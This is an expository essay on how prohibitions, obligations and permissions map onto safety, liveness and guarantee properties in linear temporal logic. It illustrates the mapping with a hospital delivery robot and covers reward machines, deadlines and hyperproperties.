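# Mapping prohibitions, obligations and permissions onto safety and liveness properties in temporal logic

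## What do the deontic categories and the temporal property classes mean?

A norm is a prohibition, an obligation or a permission. Deontic logic studies norms and what follows from them. Temporal logic describes sequences of states, and computer scientists use it to specify how a program or robot should behave over its whole run. The two fields meet when someone wants a machine to follow rules, because people write the rules in terms of what is forbidden, required or permitted, while many of the tools for checking or training the machine take temporal formulas as input.

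Suppose a hospital delivery robot is subject to three norms: it must never enter the isolation ward, it must deliver the medicine, and it may use the lift. A common mapping from norms to temporal logic treats the prohibition as a safety property (nothing bad happens) and the obligation as a liveness property (something good eventually happens), but puts the permission in neither class. The mapping is appealing because an observer can point to the moment the robot enters the ward, whereas if the delivery has no deadline, there is no moment at which the observer can declare that duty broken. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, gives a similar pair for a robot that carries packages across a bridge. Not pushing people into the water is a safety property, and eventually pulling out someone who cannot climb out but will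 not drown is a liveness property.

Whether the mapping holds beyond such well-chosen cases depends on what the words on each side mean, and they have exact definitions.

### Obligation, prohibition and permission

Standard deontic logic, the benchmark system of the field, takes obligation as its one primitive notion. O p means that p is obligatory, where p is any statement that can be true or false. With ¬ for "not", the definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* come to this:

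- p is forbidden when O ¬p: its opposite is obligatory.
- p is permitted, P p, when ¬O ¬p: its opposite is not obligatory.

Here w means "the robot is in the ward", d means "the robot hands over the medicine" and l means "the robot is in the lift". The three norms become O ¬w, O d and ¬O ¬l. One could equally start from permission and define O p as ¬P ¬p, which is why logicians call O and P duals. Some authors also use a symbol for prohibition, usually F, but temporal logicians use F for "eventually", so it is safer to express prohibition in plain words.

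Under these definitions, every statement is obligatory, forbidden or optional, where optional means that neither the statement nor its negation is obligatory. The permitted statements are the obligatory and optional ones. The three classes are disjoint only if obligations never conflict, that is, if O p and O ¬p never both hold. Standard deontic logic takes this as an axiom, so it cannot describe a hospital whose rulebook both requires and forbids the lift.

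The usual semantics uses possible worlds. Relative to any given world, at least one world is acceptable. A proposition p is obligatory if it is true in all the acceptable worlds, permitted if it is true in some of them, and forbidden if it is true in none. These definitions follow the logic of necessity and possibility, except that p can be obligatory and still be false, whereas anything necessary is true. People and robots break rules, so the actual world may not be one of the acceptable ones.

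Georg Henrik von Wright, who launched modern deontic logic in the 1950s, left open whether permission is just the absence of a prohibition. In *The Analysis of Norms*, a chapter in the Gifford Archives, he treated "ought" and "must not" as interdefinable but considered it debatable whether "may" and "must not" are, so he kept a separate symbol for permission. A later chapter in the Gifford Archives notes that equating permission with the absence of a prohibition would, oddly, permit an agent to do anything it is unable to do. For example, a delivery robot without wings would be permitted to fly.

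The literature deals with this by distinguishing two notions. A weak permission is the mere absence of a prohibition, the ¬O ¬p of the definition above. A strong permission is an explicit norm that permits something and overrides a prohibition or obligation to the contrary. Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre (2023), in *Permissive and regulative norms in deontic logic*, build the override into obligation itself: something is obligatory if the duty-imposing norms yield it and no strong permission to the contrary exists. ("Strong permission" has a second technical sense too, as *Obligation, Free Choice, and the Logic of Weakest Permissions* notes. The explicit kind is von Wright's.)

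In one hospital, no rule mentions the lift, so the delivery robot has a weak permission to use it. In another, a rule bans machines from the lifts, but a further rule allows the delivery robot to ride while it carries medicine. If the first hospital adopts the same ban, its robot loses that permission. The second hospital's robot may still ride while carrying medicine because its permission was written as an exception to the ban.

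Von Wright also separated a norm's character (ought, may or must not) from its content, and both from its occasion, the times to which the norm applies. An order can cover every occasion of some kind, as in "Shut the window whenever it starts raining". It can also require the act on at least one occasion without specifying which, although he wondered whether such prescriptions are genuine when the number of occasions is unlimited. On this analysis, a norm's character does not determine how it applies over time, contrary to the common mapping, in which "must not" covers every moment and "ought" only some moment or other.

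### Traces and linear temporal logic

A trace is an infinite sequence of states, each labelled with the atomic facts true in it, and represents one complete history of a system. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) extends a finite run to an infinite one by repeating its last state forever. A property is a set of traces, and a system has the property when all its traces are in the set.

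Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for describing such sets. Manolios and Trefler credit Amir Pnueli with proposing temporal logic for specifying and verifying reactive systems, which keep interacting with their surroundings. An LTL formula is true or false of a single trace. The table gives the five operators. In its examples, c stands for "the robot is in the corridor", exactly one of c, l, w and d is true in each state, and the dots mean that the last letter repeats forever.

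| Formula | True of a trace when | Example trace |
|---|---|---|
| X l (next) | l is true in the second state | c, l, c, … |
| G ¬w (always) | w is false in every state, including the present one | c, l, d, c, … |
| F d (eventually) | d is true in at least one state, now or later | c, c, l, d, c, … |
| c U d (until) | d is true in some state, and c is true in every state before it | c, c, d, l, … |
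| c W d (weak until) | c U d is true, or c is true forever | c, c, c, … |

Only X and U need truth conditions of their own. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (Governatori 2014) lists the equivalences that define the others: F p is "true until p", G p is ¬F ¬p, and p W q is "p U q or G p". The last row of the table shows how the two kinds of until differ. A robot that waits in the corridor forever satisfies c W d but violates c U d, because U requires the delivery to happen.

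Operators also nest. G F d is true when, at every point on the trace, a delivery is happening or still lies ahead, which means there are infinitely many deliveries. F G c is true when the robot eventually stays in the corridor forever. The order matters, since the trace that alternates c, d, c, d forever satisfies G F c but not F G c.

A system can lack both a property and its negation. If the robot delivers on some runs and breaks down on others, then some of its traces violate F d and the rest violate ¬F d, so the robot has neither property.

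The natural way to classify a norm, such as a prohibition, as safety or liveness is to classify the set of traces that comply with it, since the norm is not itself a set of traces. In *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni define a compliance formula for a set of norms as an LTL formula true of exactly those traces on which none of the norms is violated. For a standing duty that p be true whenever q is, they give G(q → p), where the arrow means "if … then". This formula picks out the traces that respect the obligation but does not mark them as the ones that ought to happen, so, as they note, it does not mean "p is obligatory when q".

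### Safety, liveness and guarantee

Leslie Lamport introduced the informal distinction between safety and liveness in 1977, in a paper on proving multiprocess programs correct. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. A programmer proves safety by finding an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Proving liveness involves finding a quantity that keeps falling but cannot fall forever, so that the good thing must eventually happen. Lamport later defined safety formally, and Alpern and Schneider gave the formal definition of liveness that is now standard. Both definitions can be stated in terms of prefixes, the finite beginnings of traces.

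A property is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a bad prefix, meaning a finite beginning whose every continuation also violates the property. The violation therefore happens at an identifiable point in the trace. Alpern and Schneider's examples include mutual exclusion (two processes are never in their critical sections at once) and first-come-first-served service.

A property is a liveness property if every finite trace can be continued in some way that satisfies it, so whatever has happened so far, the good thing can still happen. Equivalently, the set of prefixes of a liveness property is the set of all finite traces (Tripakis, 2019, *Safety and Liveness*).

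A property is a guarantee property, also called a co-safety property, if every trace that satisfies it has a good prefix, meaning a finite beginning after which every continuation satisfies the property. The negation of a guarantee property is a safety property, and vice versa. For example, "the robot eventually enters the ward" (F w) is a guarantee property, and its negation, "the robot never enters the ward" (G ¬w), is a safety property.

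The main patterns are as follows, assuming that p and q are independent facts, each true in some states and false in others.

| Formula | Hospital example | Safety | Liveness | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬p | never enter the ward | yes | no | no |
| F p | deliver the medicine at some time | no | yes | yes |
| G F p | keep making deliveries forever | no | yes | no |
| p U q | keep the medicine cold until delivery, and deliver it | no | no | yes |

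For G ¬p, any beginning that contains a p-state is a bad prefix, and no beginning is a good prefix, since the next state might always be a p-state. F p is a liveness property because one can append a p-state to any beginning. It is also a guarantee property because once p has been true, no continuation can violate F p. The two classes therefore overlap, and "deliver the medicine" belongs to both.

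G F p is a liveness property but not a guarantee property. No finite record can confirm it, because the robot may still stop after a thousand deliveries. No finite record can refute it either, because the robot may still start again after a thousand idle days. Alpern and Schneider's example of starvation freedom, which requires a process to make progress infinitely often, follows the same pattern. They use it to point out an asymmetry in Lamport's informal wording, in which a bad thing is always a discrete event but a good thing can be an infinite collection of events.

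The formula p U q, as in "the medicine stays cold until it is delivered", is neither a safety nor a liveness property. If the medicine warms up before delivery, no continuation can satisfy the formula, so it is not liveness. If the medicine stays cold forever but never arrives, the trace violates the formula without having a bad prefix, so it is not safety.

The definition of liveness allows any sequence of states as a continuation, including those the robot could never bring about. Whether a formula is a liveness property therefore doesn't depend on what is possible in the hospital. F d remains a liveness property even if the last dose in the building has been smashed, because some continuation still contains a delivery.

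Alpern and Schneider argue that no definition of liveness more permissive than theirs would do. If some finite beginning ruled a property out for good, that beginning would be a bad thing that the property forbids, so the property would be partly a safety property. They also tried narrower definitions. One of them, absolute liveness, requires that any trace satisfying the property still satisfy it after any finite beginning is put in front. This excludes "every order eventually leads to a delivery". A trace without orders or deliveries satisfies that property, but if a single order is put in front, no delivery ever follows. A duty to respond to requests is a very clear case of "something good eventually happens", so absolute liveness looks too narrow. Alpern and Schneider admit that they cannot prove their own definition correct, because "good thing" and "bad thing" are too loose for proof.

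Neufeld and colleagues use the term "safety fragment" for the LTL formulas that use X, G and F but not U. The term can mislead, because the fragment includes F p, which is not a safety property by the definitions above. Claims that a tool handles "safety specifications" therefore need to be checked against the formulas the tool accepts.

### Every property has a safety part and a liveness part

The case of p U q is less awkward than it looks, because the formula splits cleanly:

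p U q = (p W q) ∧ F q

where ∧ means "and". The weak until is a safety property: the medicine never gets warm before delivery. F q is a liveness property: delivery happens. Alpern and Schneider proved that a split of this kind always exists. Every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

Every property Q is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The safety property is the closure of Q, which is the smallest safety property that contains Q. It consists of all traces whose every finite beginning can be extended to a trace in Q. The liveness property consists of all traces that are in Q or outside the closure. A trace is in both sets exactly when it is in Q, so their intersection is Q. The second set is a liveness property because every finite beginning can be extended to a trace in it. If some continuation gives a trace in Q, that trace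 is also in the second set. If no continuation does, every trace with that beginning lies outside the closure and is therefore in the second set.

Applied to p U q, the recipe gives p W q as the closure and "at some time q is true or p is false" as the liveness part. This is slightly weaker than F q, but combining either one with p W q gives p U q, so the liveness half of a split is not unique. The decomposition can also be automated. Manolios and Trefler describe a follow-up in which Alpern and Schneider split any Büchi automaton, a finite machine that accepts or rejects infinite traces, into one automaton for the safety part and one for the liveness part. LTL formulas can be translated into such automata, so they can be split the same way.

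By the theorem, any norm that has a compliance formula can be split into a safety part and a liveness part, so one should ask what those parts are rather than which class the norm belongs to. A norm that is not a safety property need not be a liveness property. It may well combine the two, as "keep it cold until you deliver it" does.

The set of all traces is the only property that is both a safety property and a liveness property. Any trace that a safety property excludes has a bad prefix, and a liveness property has no bad prefixes. A requirement that excludes at least one trace is therefore a safety property, a liveness property, or a mixture of the two that belongs to neither class. Permissions are a problem because no trace violates one, so a permission excludes nothing and falls into both classes.

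Safety and liveness also behave differently when norms are combined. Alpern and Schneider observe that the intersection of safety properties is again a safety property, so a hundred prohibitions of the form G ¬p combine into a single safety property, though possibly one that no trace satisfies. The intersection of liveness properties need not be a liveness property. For example, "the robot eventually parks in the corridor for good" and "the robot eventually parks in the lift for good" are both liveness properties, but no trace satisfies both. Alpern and Schneider also prove that, if there are at least two states, every property is the intersection of two liveness properties. Someone who has checked that each obligation in a list is a liveness property therefore knows very little about the list as a whole.

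### Rewards and reward machines

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error on numerical rewards. It usually models the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state, and a reward function that assigns a number to each step. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Neufeld and colleagues use a labelled version, in which every state carries the set of atomic facts true in it. The labels turn each run into a trace, so LTL formulas can be true or false of what the agent does. In the simplest form of Dargasz's package task, the state is the robot's position, the actions are moves in four directions, and the reward is 1 for reaching the destination and 0 for everything else.

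The agent looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected sum of its rewards. Over an endless run that sum could be infinite, so later rewards are usually discounted. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the value of a run is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where rₜ is the reward for step t. Dargasz suggests a γ close to 1, such as 0.99, for a task whose only reward comes at the end. If the reward for a delivery is 1, then with γ = 0.99 a delivery on the first step is worth 1, a delivery on the 101st step about 0.37, and no delivery 0. A reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 100. The formula F d is true whether the delivery is early or late.

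An ordinary reward function depends only on the current step, but many norms depend on history. Suppose the robot should be rewarded for a delivery only if it has stayed out of the ward on the way. Its position when it hands over the medicine is not enough to determine this. A reward machine keeps track of the relevant history. It is a finite automaton that reads the labels of the states the agent visits and gives a reward on each transition. Here it needs three states: "clean", where it starts, "breached" and "done". If it reads w while clean, it moves to "breached" and gives −1. If it reads d while clean, it moves to "done" and gives 1. Every other transition gives 0, including a delivery after a breach. The training algorithm then works on pairs made of the robot's state and the machine's state, and over these pairs the process is Markov again. Neufeld and colleagues describe the same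 product construction for an automaton that comes from an LTL formula. The construction increases the number of states, so a hospital floor with a thousand positions becomes a process with three thousand states.

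## Is every prohibition a safety property?

The common mapping of prohibitions to safety properties is right for the robot's ban on the isolation ward. Once the robot has entered the ward, the trace so far is a bad prefix for the compliance formula G ¬w, because no continuation can change a state that has already occurred. On the trace c, c, w, c, c, …, the robot leaves the ward immediately and never returns, but G ¬w is still false.

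*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) requires the "bad thing" in a safety property to be finitely observable, meaning that someone can detect it in finite time, and irremediable, meaning that no later event makes up for it. The second condition concerns the formula and has no bearing on whether the violation is forgiven. If the hospital disinfects the ward and lets the matter drop, G ¬w is still false of that trace.

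A monitor, a program that watches a run as it happens, can therefore report a breach of G ¬w but can never certify compliance. *On monitoring linear temporal properties* (Havelund and Peled, 2023) works out which verdicts a monitor can reach for each kind of formula. Monitors can detect breaches of many everyday prohibitions. In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little use a simulated supermarket with twelve monitors, which check for violations such as leaving with unpaid food, running into another shopper or pulling out more than one cart. All twelve violations happen at a definite moment. This is weak evidence about prohibitions in general, though, because anyone who writes monitors will choose prohibitions whose breaches a monitor can detect.

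### Conditional and temporary prohibitions

Most prohibitions apply only in some circumstances. "Do not use the lift while the fire alarm is sounding" has the form G(q → ¬p), where q means the alarm is sounding and p means the person is in the lift. A bad prefix ends in a state where both are true. The condition makes the prohibition easier to comply with, but every breach still happens at a specific moment, so the formula is a safety property.

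The condition may also concern the past. One of Clarkson and Schneider's examples is a security policy that forbids a system from writing to the network after reading from a file. In LTL this is G(read → X G ¬write). Neither action alone violates the policy, so a bad prefix must contain a read followed by a write. A monitor for this policy only has to remember whether a read has occurred.

A prohibition that lapses has the form ¬p W r. Suppose the robot must stay out of the ward until a nurse gives the all-clear. A bad prefix is one in which the robot enters before any all-clear. If the all-clear never comes, the robot complies by staying out forever. The formula needs the weak until because, under ¬p U r, the robot would then be in breach even if it had stayed out.

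It is easy to pick the wrong one. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, give a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot four norms in LTL, one of which is not to talk to humans while they are speaking. With s for "the robot speaks" and h for "the human is speaking", and leaving out the part that ranges over different humans, their formula is G(¬s U ¬h). It is equivalent to

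G(h → ¬s) ∧ G F ¬h

The first half is the ordinary conditional prohibition, which is a safety property. The second half is a liveness property that requires the human to pause infinitely often. If the human talked forever, even a silent robot would violate the norm. Replacing U with W removes the second half and leaves G(h → ¬s). The difference hardly matters in a house where people eventually stop talking, but with U the norm constrains the human as well as the robot.

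### Forbidding something that takes forever

"Do not leave the patient untreated forever" is also a prohibition. Let t mean "the patient receives treatment". The forbidden course of events is G ¬t, so the compliance formula is ¬G ¬t, which is equivalent to the liveness property F t. However long the patient has waited, treatment may still come, so no finite record shows a breach. A monitor can therefore certify compliance once treatment happens but can never report a violation, which is the reverse of the situation for a safety property.

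Examples like this are ordinary. Termination, a standard liveness property in Alpern and Schneider, requires that a program not run forever. "Do not give up deliveries for good" forbids F G ¬d, where d is a delivery, and therefore requires G F d, which no finite record can confirm or refute. "Do not take a wheelchair and never bring it back" has the form G(q → F p), where q is taking the wheelchair and p is returning it. This is also a liveness property, because the person can still comply by returning the wheelchair later, however long they have kept it.

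Adding a time limit to a liveness property makes it a safety property. One of the supermarket monitors detects shoppers who stay too far from their cart for too long. Once the limit has passed, the shopper has broken the rule and nothing they do later can change that, so the prohibition is a safety property. "Do not leave the patient untreated for more than an hour" is also a safety property, although it differs from the liveness example by only a few words.

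A prohibition is a safety property exactly when what it forbids is a guarantee property, meaning that whenever the forbidden course of events occurs, some finite beginning already settles that it has. This is because complying with a prohibition on φ means satisfying ¬φ, and negation turns guarantee properties into safety properties and back. "The robot enters the ward at some time" is a guarantee property, so prohibiting it gives a safety property. "The patient never receives treatment" is not a guarantee property, because nobody can establish "never" at any finite point.

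Prohibitions that fail the test are not necessarily liveness properties. Alpern and Schneider note that neither safety nor liveness is closed under complement, and the complement of a safety property is a guarantee property, which may or may not be liveness. For example, the formula p, which says that p holds in the first state, is a safety property because a first state without p is a bad prefix. Its complement, ¬p, is a guarantee property because the same first state is a good prefix for it. But ¬p is not a liveness property, because no continuation of a trace that begins with p can satisfy it. A hospital that tells its robot not to start the shift in the ward has issued a prohibition of this kind, which is both a safety and a guarantee property because the first state determines whether the robot complied.

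Some prohibitions are neither safety nor liveness properties. Suppose the hospital forbids the robot to start with a partly charged battery or to go forever without a delivery. The compliance formula is f ∧ F d, where f means "the battery is full" and d means "the robot makes a delivery". Havelund and Peled give a formula of this form as their example of a guarantee property that is not liveness. It is not liveness because a robot that starts half charged has already failed. It is not safety either, since a robot that starts full and never delivers violates the formula without producing a bad prefix.

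### Why the word "not" decides nothing

Forbidding p is the same as requiring ¬p, so any requirement can be reworded as a prohibition by negating it twice. For example, "deliver the medicine" becomes "do not fail to deliver the medicine". Both wordings have the same set of compliant traces, and whether a property is safety or liveness depends only on that set, so the rewording does not change the classification.

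Havelund and Peled classify temporal properties by whether their violations are always, sometimes or never detectable at a finite point, and likewise for their satisfactions. This gives nine disjoint classes, and they supply an LTL formula for each. For any such formula ψ, the prohibition "ψ must not fail" has ψ as its compliance formula. Prohibitions therefore occur in all nine classes.

Conversely, a positive norm can be a safety property. Kasenberg and Scheutz's robot has a duty to ensure that all rooms are clean, G roomsClean, and a prohibition on being damaged, G ¬robotDamaged. Both are safety properties because any state with a dirty room or a damaged robot completes a bad prefix.

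In Scheutz and Little's experiment, the obligation and prohibition wordings are equivalent in most states. Their learner observes a shopper who follows the norms. If it observes only one action in a state, it classifies that action as obligatory there and every unobserved action as forbidden. On a task of walking to the shopping baskets, it learned a single obligatory action for 278 of the 349 accessible, non-goal states. In each of those 278 states, an obligation such as "you must go north" excludes the same traces as the prohibition "you must not do anything except go north". Scheutz and Little acknowledge that it is doubtful whether the learner has found real norms, since a shopper may avoid an action merely because it is slow.

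Some researchers do write norms in a way that fits the common mapping. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) build simulated agents that learn the norms of a small society of apple-pickers by watching its members. They sort the norms into maintenance-based prohibitions, which must hold at all times, such as "Don't empty the apple orchard", and achievement-based obligations, which set a goal to reach, such as "Pay the cleaner in the next 30 steps". They note that the distinction "is not fundamental", because either kind can be rewritten as the other by negating the effects, but they kept it because these wordings seemed more natural.

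The formal definitions support the caveat. A prohibition consists of a set of actions and an effect, and an agent violates it by taking one of the actions and producing the effect, as when it moves onto a cell with apples in someone else's territory. An obligation consists of a trigger, a goal and a number of steps, and an agent violates it by failing to reach the goal within that many steps of the trigger. A finite history is enough to show either violation, so under these definitions both prohibitions and obligations are safety properties, and the distinction between them does not match the one between safety and liveness.

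The distinction still matters to the agents, because they can respect a prohibition by avoiding certain single moves, whereas a triggered obligation makes them stop collecting apples and plan a route to a goal. But this difference also comes from the content of the norms. If the second norm had been written as the prohibition "don't leave the cleaner unpaid for 30 steps", the agents would have needed the same plan.

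The distinction between acts and omissions doesn't match the distinction between safety and liveness. A defender of the mapping could reply that "do not leave the patient untreated forever" is really an obligation, because genuine prohibitions forbid doing things and genuine obligations forbid leaving them undone. This has some merit, since the sentence does seem different in kind from "keep out of the ward". But Kasenberg and Scheutz's robot must not injure humans or allow them to be injured. Allowing an injury is an omission, yet the injury happens at a definite moment, and the formula is a safety property. If the defender instead counts as genuine only those prohibitions whose breach has a bad prefix, the mapping becomes true by definition and no longer helps anyone classify a norm.

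### Prohibitions that compare traces

Every prohibition so far has had a compliance formula, even if the formula was not a safety property. Some prohibitions have no such formula, because no single trace can show a violation. Examples are "do not treat equal applicants differently" and "do not leak the secret".

Suppose a program decides applications for a training course, one per run. Let q mean "the applicant is qualified", n "the applicant lives north of the river" and a "the program has accepted the applicant". The rule is that equally qualified applicants must get the same decision. In the two traces below, the last state repeats forever.

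| | First state | Second state onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Trace 1 | q, n | q, n, a |
| Trace 2 | q | q |

In trace 1 the program accepts a qualified applicant from the north. In trace 2 it turns down a qualified applicant from the south. A program with only one of these traces complies with the rule, since it treats nobody differently from anybody else, but a program with both traces breaks it.

No set of permitted traces can produce these verdicts. The set would have to contain trace 1 because the first program complies, and trace 2 because the second does. But a program has a property when all its traces are in the set, so the program with both traces would also comply. The rule is therefore not a property in the sense of a set of traces, and no LTL formula expresses it.

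Clarkson and Schneider introduced hyperproperties to handle such rules. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, and a system satisfies it when the complete set of the system's traces is one of those sets. For the admissions rule, the hyperproperty contains {trace 1} and {trace 2} but not {trace 1, trace 2}.

Safety can also be defined for hyperproperties. The bad thing is now a finite set of finite traces. A hyperproperty is a safety hyperproperty if every system that violates it exhibits such a set, and neither longer runs nor additional runs can then restore compliance. In the example, the first two states of trace 1 and the first two states of trace 2 together form a bad thing. Clarkson and Schneider call the hyperproperty 2-safety because two traces are always enough to show a violation. A rule that a system must never, across all its runs, output all k shares of a divided secret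 is k-safety, since the system may output each share in a different run.

Koleini, Clarkson and Micinski (2013), in *A temporal logic of security*, extend LTL with quantifiers over traces and call the result HyperLTL. In it, the admissions rule says that for every two traces of the program,

(q₁ ↔ q₂) → G(a₁ ↔ a₂)

where the subscripts show which trace a fact belongs to and ↔ means "exactly when". One can also get back to ordinary safety by running two copies of the program side by side, so that each state of the combined system is a pair of states. Clarkson and Schneider prove that every k-safety hyperproperty of a system corresponds to an ordinary safety property of k copies of it. For the admissions program, a bad prefix of the doubled system is a run in which two equally qualified applicants receive different decisions. This helps someone who has the program and can run it twice, but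 it does not help a monitor that sees a single application.

Whether a rule compares traces also depends on what one trace records. If a single run handled all the year's applicants in turn, both decisions would appear on the same trace, and "no applicant gets a different decision from an equally qualified earlier applicant" would be an ordinary safety property.

Some secrecy policies are safety hyperproperties and others are liveness hyperproperties. One policy requires that if two runs look the same at the start to a user without clearance, they continue to look the same to that user. This is a safety hyperproperty, where the bad thing is a pair of runs that diverge. A more permissive policy allows the system to behave unpredictably but requires that, for any two of its runs, it also has a third that combines the secret inputs of the first with the public events of the second. No finite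 set of observed runs can refute this, because the third run may exist unobserved. Clarkson and Schneider show that policies of this kind are liveness hyperproperties, meaning that any finite set of observations is compatible with some compliant system.

The permissive version also has the odd consequence that removing behaviour from a compliant system can make it non-compliant. For example, a system that arbitrarily outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit complies, because its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. If the system is restricted so that it always outputs the secret bit, it no longer complies, even though it does nothing that the original system could not do. This cannot happen with a prohibition such as G ¬w, because removing traces from a compliant system leaves only compliant traces.

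A prohibition can also apply to an average. The rule "Do not keep patients waiting more than an hour on average", taken over all runs of a hospital's booking system, is a liveness hyperproperty, because enough short waits in other runs can offset any finite record of long ones. A one-hour cap on each wait would be an ordinary safety property, but a much stricter rule.

| Prohibition | Formula | Class |
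|---|---|---|
| Never p | G ¬p | safety |
| Never p while q | G(q → ¬p) | safety |
| Never p after q | G(q → X G ¬p) | safety |
| No p until r | ¬p W r | safety |
| No p until r, and r must come | ¬p U r | guarantee, but neither safety nor liveness |
| Do not start with p | ¬p | safety and guarantee |
| Do not leave p undone forever | F p | liveness and guarantee |
| Do not give up p for good | G F p | liveness |
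| Do not do q and then never p | G(q → F p) | liveness |
| Do not decide equal cases differently | for every two traces, (q₁ ↔ q₂) → G(a₁ ↔ a₂) | safety hyperproperty |
| Do not exceed an average over all runs | none in LTL | liveness hyperproperty |

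## Are obligations liveness properties, and what does a deadline change?

The other half of the common mapping pairs obligations with liveness. Fiadeiro and Maibaum (1991), in *Temporal Reasoning over Deontic Specifications*, derived liveness properties from the obligations in a specification and safety properties from its permissions. The pairing is right for "deliver the medicine" if there is no deadline. With a deadline, the robot can break the duty at a definite moment, so the duty is no longer a liveness property.

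### The life cycle of an obligation

An obligation begins with a trigger, such as an order for medicine, and remains in force until the agent discharges it by doing what it requires or until it expires. *Collective Imperatives and Deadlines* (Gasparini, Norman and colleagues, 2015) specifies these parts separately in a model of a coastguard with drones, helicopters and boats. When an unauthorized boat appears in a restricted area, the coastguard must intercept it within three time steps. If the boat leaves the area first, the obligation expires without being violated.

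Governatori (2014), in *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes*, classifies obligations by what it takes to meet them while they are in force. His examples come from Australian law, mainly a consumer code for telephone companies:

- A punctual obligation is in force at a single moment, and its content must hold then. A company must acknowledge a complaint immediately if the customer makes it in person or by telephone.
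- The content of a maintenance obligation must hold at every moment while the obligation is in force. A company must refrain from credit-management action over a disputed amount for as long as the complaint about it is unresolved. As Governatori notes, this maintenance obligation implements a prohibition.
- The content of an achievement obligation must hold at least once while the obligation is in force. A company must acknowledge an emailed complaint within two working days.

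An agent can fulfil some achievement obligations before they come into force, and Governatori calls these preemptive. For example, a law against money laundering lets people report some movements of cash at any time before the cash moves. An obligation to acknowledge a complaint is not preemptive, because nobody can acknowledge a complaint before receiving it.

In the formulas below, q is the trigger, p is the content of the obligation, r is the event that ends a maintenance obligation, and Xᵏ means X repeated k times.

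| Obligation | Formula | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Punctual | G(q → p) | safety |
| Punctual, k steps after the trigger | G(q → Xᵏ p) | safety |
| Maintenance | G(q → (p W r)) | safety |
| Achievement, open-ended, no credit for early performance | G(q → F p) | liveness |
| Achievement, open-ended, with credit for early performance | F q → F p | liveness |
| Achievement within k steps, no credit for early performance | G(q → (p ∨ X p ∨ … ∨ Xᵏ p)) | safety |

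Only the open-ended achievement obligations are liveness properties, for the same reason as F p: it is never too late to perform.

The formula F q → F p is true if the trigger q never occurs or if the agent performs the required act p at any time, even before q. De Giacomo, Hagemeier and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations*, use this pattern for conditional goals in a method that constructs controllers automatically. Suppose a hospital requires an allergy form from everyone who books an operation. A patient who handed in the form last month and books today satisfies F q → F p, but must hand in another form to satisfy G(q → F p).

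No obligation is a liveness property under Governatori's definitions, because each has a last moment at which it is in force, and by then it is clear whether the agent has met it. In *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, Governatori considers a simpler translation that uses G for maintenance obligations and F for achievement obligations. This translation leaves out the last moment, which turns achievement obligations from safety properties into liveness properties.

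### A deadline of k steps

Suppose the robot must deliver the medicine within three steps of the start. With d for the delivery, F d becomes

d ∨ X d ∨ XX d ∨ XXX d

This covers four states, because the starting state counts as step 0. In the two traces below, c means the robot is in the corridor, and the robot stays there forever after the last column.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
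| Compliant trace | c | c | d | c | c |
| Violating trace | c | c | c | c | d |

On the compliant trace, the beginning c, c, d is a good prefix because no continuation can undo the delivery. On the violating trace, the beginning c, c, c, c is a bad prefix, and the delivery at step 4 comes too late. Both traces satisfy F d.

Every trace has either a good or a bad prefix by step 3, so the formula is both a safety property and a guarantee property. It isn't a liveness property, because no continuation of four states without a delivery can satisfy it. More generally, *Closure and Complexity of Temporal Causality* (2025) identifies the properties that are both safety and guarantee with those that need no temporal operator except X. Whether a trace satisfies such a formula depends only on a fixed number of steps.

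Like the ban on entering the ward, a standing duty to deliver within three steps of every order is a safety property but not a guarantee property. One late delivery violates it permanently, but no finite number of on-time deliveries is enough to satisfy it, because a later delivery could still be late.

The length of the deadline doesn't change the property's class. "Deliver within a million steps" is still a safety property, though a monitor might have to wait a million steps to report a breach. No deadline gives a formula equivalent to F d, because there is always a trace on which the robot makes its only delivery one step too late.

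By the standard definition, a duty to intercept a boat within three steps is a safety property, because once the boat has stayed in the area for three steps and nobody has intercepted it, no later event can remove the violation. Gasparini and colleagues describe this duty as a liveness property, presumably because it requires something to happen. Their implementation is closer to the standard definition. It gives each active obligation a timer, so the duty amounts to never letting a timer run out while the boat is there and nobody has intercepted it.

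The timers slow down verification because the model checker has to explore every value they can take. With three coastguard agents, two unauthorized boats and all the norms switched on, Gasparini and colleagues' check covered 870,165 states and took 25 hours. Cutting the deadlines from three steps to one reduced this to 75,245 states and 16 minutes.

Some obligations continue after their deadlines, and Governatori calls these perdurant. For example, a company that fails to acknowledge an email within two working days must still acknowledge it. *Meeting the Deadline*, by Dignum, Broersen and colleagues, contrasts a traffic fine, which the driver still owes after the due date, with a conference paper, which is pointless to submit late.

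A compliance formula can't express whether a duty survives its deadline. Adding F p to "p within k steps" doesn't change which traces comply, because every trace that meets the deadline already satisfies F p. The duty's survival matters only on traces that contain a violation, and the compliance formula excludes all of those. After a missed deadline, however, a surviving duty is an open-ended achievement obligation, so a duty can start as a safety property and become a liveness property when the agent violates it.

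### A deadline set by an event

Often the deadline is an event instead of a number of steps. Let e mean "the operation begins", and suppose the robot must deliver the medicine before the operation. There are two natural formulas:

- ¬e W d: the operation does not begin before the delivery.
- ¬e U d: the operation does not begin before the delivery, and the delivery happens.

Both ¬e W d and ¬e U d are false if the operation (e) begins before the medicine is delivered (d). They differ only if neither event ever happens, in which case ¬e W d is true and ¬e U d is false. ¬e W d is a safety property, whereas ¬e U d is neither safety nor liveness.

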